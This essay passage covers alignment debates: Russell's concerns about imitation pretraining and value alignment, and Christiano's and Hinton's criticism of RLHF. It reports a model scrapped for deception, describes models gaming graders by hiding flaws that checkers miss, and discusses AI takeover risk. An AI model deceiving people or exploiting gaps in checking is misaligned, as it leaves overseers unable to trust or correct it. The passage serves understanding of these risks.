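Russell has criticized language models partly because they are first trained to imitate human text. In talks from 2023 onward, he argued that this training may pass on human goals. People write to persuade, sell, win arguments or gain affection, and a network that learns to produce such writing may acquire something like those goals and pursue them for itself. Assistance games were meant to have machines help people achieve their goals without adopting those goals as their own, a distinction that imitation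 makes less clear.

It is uncertain whether pretraining gives models human goals. A model can predict an angry letter without being angry, and later training discourages many of the behaviors Russell worried about. But his concern doesn't depend on models being conscious. It would apply if a model acted, in some situations, as a person with those goals would.

Russell hasn't given up the proposal. *Lessons from Stuart Russell*, a page of quotations, draws on a September 2026 podcast, "The safest AI might be one that doesn't know what we want", in which he repeated the idea behind his third principle, that whenever people make choices they provide "evidence about what we want the future to be like".

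A few weeks later OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information. InternetUA, which published the fullest account of the interview, in Ukrainian, reports that he saw the decision as predictable. In the same interview he regretted the term "value alignment", called perfect alignment unattainable, and rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

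Critics had misunderstood the term before. In *Human-Compatible AI*, an extract from his book published in Noema, Russell complains that they asked whose values he planned to install in machines, thinking he wanted to choose the values himself. He had meant "value" in the technical sense, roughly a synonym for utility, which covers "anything from pizza to paradise". In 2026 he complains instead about AI developers, who adopted the term and, in his view, aimed for a perfect match that nobody can achieve.

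Russell called perfect alignment unattainable, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. His remark does make it more important to get some parts of the design right from the start, such as how a machine interprets behavior. It also fits the policy he recommended in the interview. He criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and called instead for mandatory government certification before a model reaches the market, as with passenger aircraft. A certifier could require evidence that a model is safe without requiring a particular design, so developers who use RLHF could apply, as could any who build a general-use model with assistance games.

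### Christiano's warning about high scores

Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, reached a similar conclusion. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Field, the two called RLHF a temporary "band-aid" because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people. As models become more capable, they learn to game the grading. Hinton added that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

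The argument about omitted variables applies here too, with the grader in place of the engineer's formula. Suppose a person can check nine tenths of what makes a piece of work good. A weak model raises its score mainly by doing better work, but a stronger one may raise its score more quickly by exploiting the unchecked tenth, for instance by hiding a flaw that would take a week to find. The same gap in checking can therefore do more harm with a stronger model, even though the grader is no worse than before.

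Christiano told the audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge and nobody could stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That figure is his own judgment, but it carries weight because he had experience with the method he was criticizing and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

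Christiano and Russell agree that a system can score highly without doing what people want, but they favor different solutions. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, a judgment that would also apply to objective uncertainty. He hoped that AI systems would find a solution while they were rapidly improving. People would then have to judge whether the solution worked, and the systems proposing it would have learned from training how to satisfy a judge.
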